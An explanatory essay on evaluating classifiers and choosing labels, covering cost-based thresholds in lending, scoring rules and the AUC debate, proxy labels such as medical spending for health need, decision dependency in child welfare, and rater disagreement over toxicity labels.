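| Value to the applicant of a loan | +10 | −5 |
| Value to the applicant of a refusal | −1 | 0 |

With these values, an applicant is better off with a loan than a refusal when 10(1 − p) − 5p is greater than −(1 − p), which holds for any p below 11/16, or about 69%. Applicants whose chance of default is between 17% and 69% would gain from loans that the bank would refuse if it followed the matrix. Gupta and colleagues say that they do not mean their numbers as recommendations. Other numbers would change the applicant's upper limit, but it would match the lender's only by chance.

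The public also has interests, and there is more than one way to combine them. Gupta and colleagues add a "social planner" who compares how well men and women fare on average. If the planner wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible, the lender can keep about 98% of its maximum profit by using a separate threshold for each sex. If the planner wants no gap between the groups, the lender keeps less than 75%. The profit the lender gives up for fairness therefore depends heavily on which definition of fairness the planner uses. These figures are weak evidence about real men and women, however, because Gupta and colleagues inferred each borrower's sex from a marital-status field in the original data. According to the corrected dataset's documentation, this can't be done, because the field uses the same code for single men and for women who were not single.

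A bank might argue that it is lending its own money and so may count only its own costs. Many people would accept that argument from an ordinary lender but reject it from a public one. Either way, counting only the bank's costs is a judgment about whose interests matter, and a researcher who downloads the dataset and applies its cost matrix adopts that judgment.

### Averaging over thresholds

People who build a model often don't know what threshold its users will want. In that case, they can evaluate it over many thresholds at once with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. The best known are the Brier score and log loss, which engineers also use in training. For a person with a score of s, the penalties are as follows.

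| | Person is ill | Person is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − s)² | s² |
| Log loss | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) |

No cost ratio appears in these formulas, but each is a sum of costs over all possible thresholds. To see this, scale the costs of the two errors so that they add up to one. A clinic whose best threshold is t then has a cost of t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. It misses an ill person with a score of s whenever its threshold is above s. Adding up the cost of those misses, with equal weight for every threshold, gives

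∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)² / 2

which is half the Brier penalty. If each threshold has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) instead, the sum is

∫ₛ¹ (1/t) dt = −ln s

which is log loss. The same reasoning works for healthy people. Flores and colleagues credit the result to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

The Brier score is proportional to the average cost of errors when every threshold is equally likely. Log loss gives much more weight to extreme thresholds, counting a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much as one of 50%. If a model gives an ill patient a score of 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, whereas log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Log loss therefore suits decisions in which one kind of error is far worse than the other.

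Weighting every threshold equally puts half the weight on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, so the choice is less impartial than it may sound. Hardly anyone thinks a false alarm is worse than a miss in cancer screening. Flores and colleagues report that Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would find plausible.

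### The dispute over AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Joining the clinic's two settings and the end points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for random scores. Settings A and B share this figure because AUC describes the scores and doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) grants that this makes AUC attractive, because users don't have to choose anything and different researchers will get the same result from the same data.

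Hand objects that AUC contains cost ratios anyway, and different ones for each model. Each cost ratio has a best threshold, so someone unsure of the ratio could weight each threshold by how plausible its ratio is and average the losses. Hand proved that AUC is equivalent to such an average, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. The more people score near a threshold, the more weight it gets. In the clinic, 89% of people score below setting A's threshold, and their average score is about 0.1% if the model is calibrated. AUC therefore puts 89% of its weight on very low thresholds, and a threshold of 0.1% is best when a miss is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Another model with a different spread of scores would have different weights, even for the same disease and patients. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

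In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply that this result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users don't know how to, and a threshold that was best on past data may not be best on new data. They suppose instead that a user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. The expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on the cost ratios are the same for every model.

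The reply does show that AUC can be coherent, but few clinics would care how well a model did under the procedure it assumes for choosing a threshold. A clinic that followed this procedure would flag half the population on average. By the reply's formula, the clinic would make errors about 49% of the time with a perfect ranking and 50% with a useless one. Hand's assumption is too generous to users, but it describes what a careful user tries to do.

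Hand's alternative, the H measure, weights thresholds the same way for every model. Hand says researchers with their own view of the costs should set the weights to match it, and also report a standard version so that others can compare results. The standard weights are greatest at 50% and fall towards zero at the extremes, so a threshold of 1% counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one of 50%. This pattern is the reverse of log loss's, and it is a poor default for cancer screening.

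Both sides accept AUC as a measure of ranking. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later proposed matching the metric to how users will choose their threshold, which settles much of the dispute. AUC is reasonable for a clinic that will follow up a fixed number of the highest-scoring people but doesn't yet know how many. A clinic that decides about each patient separately needs a metric that reflects how it weighs the two kinds of error.

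### Evaluation practice and the clipped Brier score

To examine how researchers choose metrics in practice, Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. AUC was the most common at CHIL. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML. The exact percentages depend on how well the model read the papers, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the model made a fair number of mistakes.

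They argue that this is a mismatch, because in most real uses an organisation decides about each case separately and the right threshold is uncertain. Accuracy assumes a known threshold, and AUC suits decisions that compete for a limited number of places. In *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who ranks models by accuracy has implicitly chosen a cost, so the simplicity of not choosing one is an illusion. They are answering a defence similar to one that a researcher who proposes a general method might give, which is that there are no patients yet, so there are no costs to consider, and accuracy at least avoids inventing some.

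Flores and colleagues propose a clipped Brier score to meet the objection about implausible thresholds. Users state the range of thresholds they consider reasonable, such as 1.66% to 3% for offering tamoxifen. The method raises every predicted risk below the range to 1.66% and lowers every one above it to 3%. It then computes the Brier score, subtracts the score perfect predictions would get after the same clipping, and divides by the width of the range. Clipping removes differences that could not affect a decision. For example, women with estimated risks of 10% and 60% would both qualify for the drug at any threshold in the range, so distinguishing between them does not improve a model's score.

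They tested the idea on American breast cancer data with four models. Two were logistic regressions, with and without breast density as a feature. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers adjusted one of them for a 2% threshold during training. The adjusted model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. At thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a clipped score about 18% lower than theirs. The logistic regression with breast density had the best AUC, and the unadjusted XGBoost model had a slightly better ordinary log loss than the rest. An engineer who chose a model by any of these standard metrics would therefore have discarded the one most useful for the decision at hand.

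These results come from one dataset, and no model ranked patients well (the highest AUC was 0.606). The method also assumes that a positive prediction leads to the same treatment cost whether or not the patient would have become ill. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the range don't change which model scores best. Someone still has to set the range, and a woman who would take tamoxifen at a risk of 1% falls outside it. But people who can't agree on a single cost ratio may still agree on which ratios are unreasonable.

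### Grading "I don't know"

Many systems can also decline to answer. Sayin and colleagues report that most of the business systems they have encountered act only on confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. A program that sorts customers' requests, for example, hands unclear ones to staff, because misdirecting a customer is worse than making the customer wait. Sayin and colleagues assign a value of 0 to declining, 1 to a correct answer, and −k to a wrong one. If a program has a probability p of being right, answering has an average value of p − k(1 − p), so it is better than declining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

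When a model can decline to answer, scoring by accuracy sets k, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. A wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading tests of language models score "I don't know" this way and so reward confident guessing. It proposes stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With k set to this value, answering is worthwhile exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t.

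The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while a more cautious model gets 68 right, gets 2 wrong, and declines the other 30.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model that always answers | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 80 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 66 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 62 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 50 |

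The always-answering model wins only in the top row, which scores the two models by ordinary accuracy. No penalty is right for every use. A person looking for ideas may prefer a guess to a refusal, but a nurse checking a dose should not. Stating t in the instructions lets a model adapt to the penalty, but the test writers still decide which values of t to include.

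## Measured outcomes used in place of what matters

Engineers choose thresholds, weights and metrics by comparing a model's answers with the label. These comparisons do not show whether the label records what people care about. A hospital may want to know who needs care most, but no instrument measures need directly. Need is the target construct, and the label is only a proxy for it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take the distinction between what is measured and what matters from the social sciences. For example, income is the simplest proxy for socioeconomic status, but it would rank an artist with a fortune and a small income far too low. Even measuring height involves a choice, since a designer who sets a kitchen counter by people's standing height may make it useless to someone in a wheelchair. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers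 past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. An employer who used it would build existing gender and racial pay gaps into its judgments of who is good at the job.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a bad proxy. Engineers test a model on held-out examples with the same kind of label, and as Freiesleben and Zezulka stress, the resulting score at best measures performance on that dataset and that learning problem. A model that predicted salaries perfectly would get a perfect score even if salaries had little to do with quality. To find the mismatch, someone has to compare the model's output with another measure of the construct that doesn't share the proxy's flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but this would be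 weak evidence that the scores measure the risk of reoffending.

### How a car-finance company chose its label

Problem formulation means turning a practical goal into a prediction task with a population, a label and a metric. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) observed this process at a large American e-commerce firm, where one of them spent six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary of the firm, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

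Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to salary, others to whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too few labels to learn from. CarCorp did have rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The team therefore changed the task to predicting whether someone's score was above 500. The scores came as ranges, one of which, 476 to 525, included people both above and below 500, and the models could sort those people only slightly better than chance. The team considered buying more data but couldn't tell in advance whether it would help. Two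 months later the company halted the project.

By the end, the label was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether a person could get finance, which was a proxy for quality. The change of task affected people in the data, since someone with a score of 480 might still have reached a dealer who accepted such customers under matching but would have reached none under the cut-off. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. It would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals, whereas the cut-off might have sent dealers people they used to overlook. Which label is better depends on whether one cares more about each borrower's chances or about correcting dealers' biases. The staff did not debate this, and chose the label largely according to what data they had and what more data would cost.

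### Medical spending as the label for health need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and the algorithm's maker used each patient's total medical costs in the coming year as the label for need.

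The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The algorithm used the previous year's claims but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th. The audit compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

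At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The algorithm's scores were roughly calibrated for both groups when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference in cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, which affect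 poorer patients more, and to mistrust and discrimination.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the table shows their share of each outcome and the percentage who were Black.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
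| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and none was far behind on the other outcomes. Yet training on chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

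The same study reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a simulation where the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could have known in advance, so a hospital should not expect as large a rise from a new label.

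### Reported pain instead of radiologists' grades

Experts can also label data by a standard that misses something. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses Pierson and colleagues' 2021 study of osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Radiologists grade its severity in the knee from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

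Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from a racially and economically mixed group of patients, using each patient's own report of pain as the label. A model trained to imitate radiologists would have reproduced anything their grading scale missed. In a test on 1,295 patients the network had not seen, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the prediction for 43%. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's predictions accounted for much less of the gap, though still more than the grade did.

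The result matters for treatment because patients with worse grades are more likely to get surgery. If surgeons used the network's measure of severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%.

Grote and Keeling object that the study treats reported pain as the truth and assumes, without giving a causal explanation, that the source of the disparity is inside the knee. The network's only input was the X-ray, so something visible in the image must correlate with pain. This is good evidence that the old grade was incomplete, but weaker evidence that surgery would relieve the pain. The network's developers don't know which features it uses, and a visible feature can accompany pain without causing it. Only a study that followed patients after treatment could show whether surgery helps.

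### Three labels for a loan

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses lending to illustrate problem formulation. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but it predicts who will miss a payment. A lender might count a loan as bad if a payment is ever more than 90 days late. It could instead measure its profit on the loan, or whether the loan left the borrower worse off.

| Borrower | Over 90 days late? | Lender's profit | Worse off for borrowing? |
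|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time, but sells the car she needs for work to do it | No | $600 | Yes |
| Falls 100 days behind after losing a job, then pays everything with late fees | Yes | $800 | No |
| Repays in full after a month | No | −$50 | No |

Each label marks a different borrower as bad. A model trained on lateness would learn to avoid people like the second borrower, who earned the lender the most money. A model trained on profit would learn to avoid people like the third, who is the most reliable of the three but whose interest didn't cover the cost of setting up the loan. A model trained on harm would learn to avoid people like the first, whom the lender regards as a good customer.

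Lateness is the easiest of the three to record. The lender has to wait until the loan ends to record profit. Harm is the hardest, because the lender has no record of the car and someone would have to estimate how the borrower would have fared without the loan. These practical differences favour the lender's concerns over the borrower's, even if nobody intends it.

An accurately recorded label can also reflect unfairness elsewhere. In an article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus note that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A model that predicts a higher repayment risk for a disabled applicant may therefore be accurate, but better repayment data would not determine whether a bank should hold that risk against the applicant.

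### Outcomes that depend on past decisions

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The German credit data, for example, don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply to a bank. A loan officer approves 200 who can show large savings, and 10 of them (5%) default. Of the 800 whom the officer refuses, 240 (30%) would have defaulted. If the bank's records include income but not savings, a model trained on the approved loans will estimate a 5% risk for everyone with an irregular income, when the true figure for the whole group is 25%. The model can also overestimate risk if the officer refused people out of prejudice, because some of them may have been safer than the customers the bank accepted.

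More data of the same kind would not fix this, because every new loan would pass through the same officer. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses and see whether they repay. It would lose money on some loans, and some borrowers would fall into debts they couldn't repay, so the bank would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth it.

In other settings the outcome is recorded for everyone, but past decisions have changed it. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this problem decision dependency, and in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* they test whether language models allow for it. One of their settings is child welfare. When someone reports a concern about a child, a worker either screens the case in, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services, or screens it out. To decide, the worker wants to know how likely another report would be if nobody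 intervened.

X is what the worker knows about a case, and Y is the recorded outcome, which is 1 if another report follows and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome that would follow without intervention. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for cases like this one. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if no such case received intervention. The following invented figures show how much the two can differ.

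| | Type P families | Type Q families |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 800 | 100 |
| Later report among them | 80 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Screened out | 200 | 900 |
| Later report among them | 80 (40%) | 180 (20%) |
| Later report among all 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 190 (19%) |

A model trained on all the cases would give type P a risk of 16% and type Q a risk of 19%. Without intervention, the risks would be 40% and 20%. Type P looks safer because workers intervened in most of those cases and the intervention worked. An agency that followed the model would shift its attention to type Q and stop helping the type P families, whom it had been helping most.

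The usual remedy is to train only on cases that workers screened out, which gives the correct 40% and 20% here. Zhang and Coston set out the assumptions behind it. Workers must have screened out some cases of every type, or some types would have no examples to learn from. Among families with the same recorded features, the screening decision must also have been unrelated to what would have happened without intervention. Suppose workers heard fear in some callers' voices, which no database records, and so screened in the most dangerous type P cases. The 200 they screened out would be the safest of the type, so 40% would be too low, and the data can't show whether this happened.

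E[Y(0) | X] might be the wrong quantity to predict, even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose a third type of family has a risk of 60% without intervention and 55% with it. Ranking by risk without intervention puts these families first, but ranking by how much intervention would help puts type P first, because intervention lowers type P's risk by 30 percentage points and the third type's by only 5. An agency that gives priority to the worst-off children might rank by risk, while one that wants to prevent as many further reports as possible would rank by benefit. Hospitals avoid this choice when they assume that the patients with the greatest need will also benefit most.

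### Whether a bad proxy is only a mistake

A natural objection is that most of these cases involve measurement errors. On this view, a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients but predicts spending has measured the wrong thing, and better data and more careful statistics would fix the problem without involving anyone's values.

Jacobs and Wallach offer a way to test the objection. They distinguish disagreements about how to measure a construct from disagreements about what it means. They regard the second kind as disagreements about values, though they add that values also play a part in measurement. They apply the distinction mainly to definitions of fairness, but it works for other labels too. One can ask whether everyone involved would accept the better measure if it were free.

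People with different values can sometimes agree that a measure is wrong. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a person's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window. If someone was paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29, the system could count £2,000 as one month's income and cut their benefit. Ministers and claimants may disagree about how generous benefits should be, but neither has a reason to count two months' wages as one month's income. The old grading scale for knees is a similar case if the features it leaves out do cause pain.

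In other cases the parties want different things predicted. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how much financial aid it would take to attract each applicant. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship meant for one poor student, split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees, and gain an extra $240,000 over four years. A poor applicant who thinks aid should go to those who need it would object to what the university is predicting, even if the predictions are accurate. The three loan labels are another example, because a lender and a borrower could agree on every figure in the table and still want different models.

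People can disagree both about whether a label is reliable and about whether it measures what matters. Many US school districts have judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One experienced New York teacher was rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. People with different views of education can agree that such a measure is faulty. Even if the ratings were stable, they could still disagree about whether a good teacher is one who raises test scores.

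The case of the care-management algorithm is mixed in the same way. The manufacturer's response supports the objection, because the company apparently had no wish to defend the old result. It repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758. But Obermeyer and colleagues call the original label reasonable, because the programme's purpose was partly to save money.

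The table of labels helps to separate the factual correction from the value judgment. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes mainly prevent crises that would put patients in hospital and do not reduce spending overall. A hospital that cares only about money therefore has reason to switch the label from total to avoidable costs, and this factual correction alone raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. The further rise to 26.7% requires the hospital to put treating illness ahead of avoiding expensive emergencies, which is a judgment about what the programme is for. Even a count of chronic conditions treats each condition as equally important, and a label that combines health with cost must assign a weight to both.

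A mistake can also become a value judgment once someone knows about it. Better labels cost money, and anyone who decides they aren't worth the price is judging how much the remaining errors matter. In COMPAS, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Prosecutors and defence lawyers might both prefer a record of actual crimes, but none exists. A court that uses the tool anyway accepts that some people will look more dangerous because the police watch them more closely.

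### Against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, questions the legitimacy of making decisions about people with algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy. As Zhang and Coston summarise the argument, such systems have recurring harms and limitations, so their developers should bear the burden of justifying them.

Bad proxies and decision dependency are both reasons to place the burden on developers. Developers usually offer accuracy as evidence, but accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the care-management algorithm or with the child-welfare model in the example. Outsiders can rarely check for such problems. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, access they describe as unusual.

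The main reply is that people also make these decisions badly. At the hospital in the audit, doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors corrected little or none of the bias, and a model with a different label would have corrected much more. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix biased labels, and recommend investing in better ones.

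This reply is persuasive where people agree on what they want to know, because a developer can then meet the burden by comparing the scores with an independent measure, as the audit did. It is less persuasive when a lender's model predicts profit. The lender can show that the predictions are accurate, including for applicants it used to refuse, but a borrower who thinks loans should not leave people worse off would still object to using profit as the label.

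## Labels that are themselves evaluative

A rater who labels a post toxic is partly judging whether it is objectionable. Spending is a poor proxy for health need, but a hospital can record it without making such a judgment. Like "toxic", the words "hateful", "diseased" and "creditworthy" seem to mix fact with evaluation. A label that uses such a word may contain a value judgment even if raters apply it carefully and nobody has yet chosen a threshold.

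### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate with little description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which describes her as willing to face risk and also praises her. "Creditworthy" describes someone as likely to repay and suggests that they deserve a lender's trust. A bank can avoid the evaluation by recording only whether a payment was more than 90 days late, but telling a refused applicant that she isn't creditworthy reintroduces it.

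In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. The judgment may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). One example is her claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Anyone can time a commute, but psychologists have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or flourishing. A toxicity classifier learns a similar claim, that comments with certain words tend to be toxic.

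A mixed claim, such as the claim that a post is toxic, involves a value judgment even when all the facts are known. Two people could know everything about the post, including who wrote it and how readers reacted, and still disagree about whether it was toxic. Choosing a threshold is different, because a clinic that knew for certain who was ill would have no false alarms to weigh against missed cases.

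An engineer might reply that the model only predicts whether people would call a post toxic, which is a matter of fact, just as an anthropologist can report what a village considers rude without sharing its standards. Alexandrova discusses the same argument about well-being, in which scientists would study only "that which our community calls well-being". She answers that community members disagree, and that any rule for settling their disagreement is itself normative. The strength of her answer depends on how much raters disagree, and why.

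### Who calls a post toxic

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, and five were ordinary remarks in African American English. The raters also answered questions about their identities and beliefs.

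Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race in how they judged the anti-Black posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53). Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

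The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. Raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with calling these posts racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and Black and white raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts contained swearing or slurs.

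Sap and colleagues asked raters for personal impressions. Many moderation datasets instead give raters a definition to follow, but *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. It also describes a set of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of raters labeled 5% as hate speech, but every rater applied that label to only 1.3%.

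Raters disagree because their values differ, but also because they misread posts or see sarcastic remarks without the surrounding conversation. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the data and the context as well as to the rater. More context would settle some disputes about toxicity, but probably not those between people who disagree about how much harm hateful speech does.

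### Six raters against four

Suppose ten people rate a comment written in a dialect that two of them speak.

| | Speak the dialect | Don't speak it | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it toxic | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Call it harmless | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Engineers usually keep only the majority's answer. This comment gets the label "toxic", just like a comment that all ten raters called toxic, so a model trained on the labels cannot learn that the raters were split or that both speakers of the dialect found the comment harmless. If the engineers had recruited five speakers and five others, and each group had answered in the same proportions as before, about four raters would have voted "toxic" (5 × 0 + 5 × 6/8 = 3.75), and the label would have been "harmless".

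Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic, and it is labeled toxic. A model that agrees with the label is counted as correct, even though four raters disagree, and no yes-or-no answer could satisfy more than six of them. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues adjusted the usual metrics to account for such disagreement. They used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, each rated by four to ten people.

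Some of the four dissenters may have answered by mistake, so the researchers first estimated how often raters contradict themselves. Some raters had judged the same comment twice, and on comments with a split of about six to four, their two answers differed 29.1% of the time. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p is about 18%. Removing these departures leaves 54% of all answers as settled verdicts of "toxic" and 28% as settled verdicts of "not toxic", so about a third of the settled verdicts still contradict the label.

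The researchers then tested an imaginary model that always predicts the majority's answer. Its AUC would be 1 by the usual method, but was 0.73 when they compared its answers with each rater's settled opinion. A real model's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The imaginary model's score depends on how one estimates slips, and is 0.81 by a second method and 0.70 with no allowance for slips. Its sensitivity was 49%, so about half of all settled verdicts of "toxic" were on comments that the majority had judged not toxic.

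The same adjustment reduced a perfect model's accuracy to 63% for judging whether articles were credible and 80% for rating adult content. Accuracy fell only to 91% for naming objects in small photographs and 99.7% for deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. It fell most on the tasks with more evaluative labels, but the nine-point drop on photographs shows that people also disagree about things that have nothing to do with values.

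A model could instead predict that 60% of raters would call the comment toxic. That figure describes a division of opinion that may remain however much anyone learns about the comment, unlike a patient's 60% chance of having cancer, which a biopsy can resolve. The platform also still has to decide whether to remove the comment, and if it removes everything above 50%, it is back to majority voting.

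### Letting the deployer choose a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that whoever deploys a classifier should choose openly whose judgments count. They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The model predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

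The researchers asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The people who had rated the original comments were 74% white. Compared with them, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification was reversed, and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

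The 13.6% reversal rate may overstate the effect of choosing different people. The jury model was also better than the standard classifier at predicting the average rating of the people who had rated a comment, so some reversals may come from better predictions. About 86% of decisions were the same under a moderator's jury and the standard classifier. Alexandrova recommends a similar check for mixed claims, which is to make the value assumptions explicit and see whether they survive people's disagreements.

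For the remaining comments, the method shows that the choice of jury matters, but not which jury is right. The researchers warn that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. Given Sap and colleagues' results, a moderator might want to exclude raters who score high on the scale of racist beliefs, reasoning that they are bad at recognising racism. Many people would agree, but this is a moral judgment about the raters. Accuracy can't justify it, because accuracy would be measured against the labels of whichever raters remained.

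Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms will blame a jury for decisions that are the platforms' own responsibility. The jurors are only predictions of how real people would judge a comment. They never discuss the comment with each other, and nobody asks those people whether the predictions are right.

### Where disease begins

Etxeberria (2018) argues that deciding which biological conditions are diseases requires judging which are bad or undesirable, even though a tumour exists whether or not anyone minds it. This matters in practice when doctors have to draw a line on a continuous scale.

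Until 2017, American doctors generally diagnosed hypertension at a blood pressure of 140/90. That year the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold to 130/80. They estimated that this change in definition alone raised the share of American adults with hypertension from 32% to 46%. They advised most of the newly diagnosed to change their habits rather than take drugs. European cardiologists kept the threshold at 140/90 in their 2018 guideline.

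Part of this disagreement was factual, because experts differed over how far new trial results applied to ordinary patients. But risk rises gradually with blood pressure, with no jump at 130 or 140, so someone has to judge how much extra risk justifies a diagnosis, which can bring worry and side effects as well as protection. A model trained on American records from after the change would learn to classify 135/85 as hypertension, unlike one trained on earlier records, though both could be perfectly accurate by their own labels.

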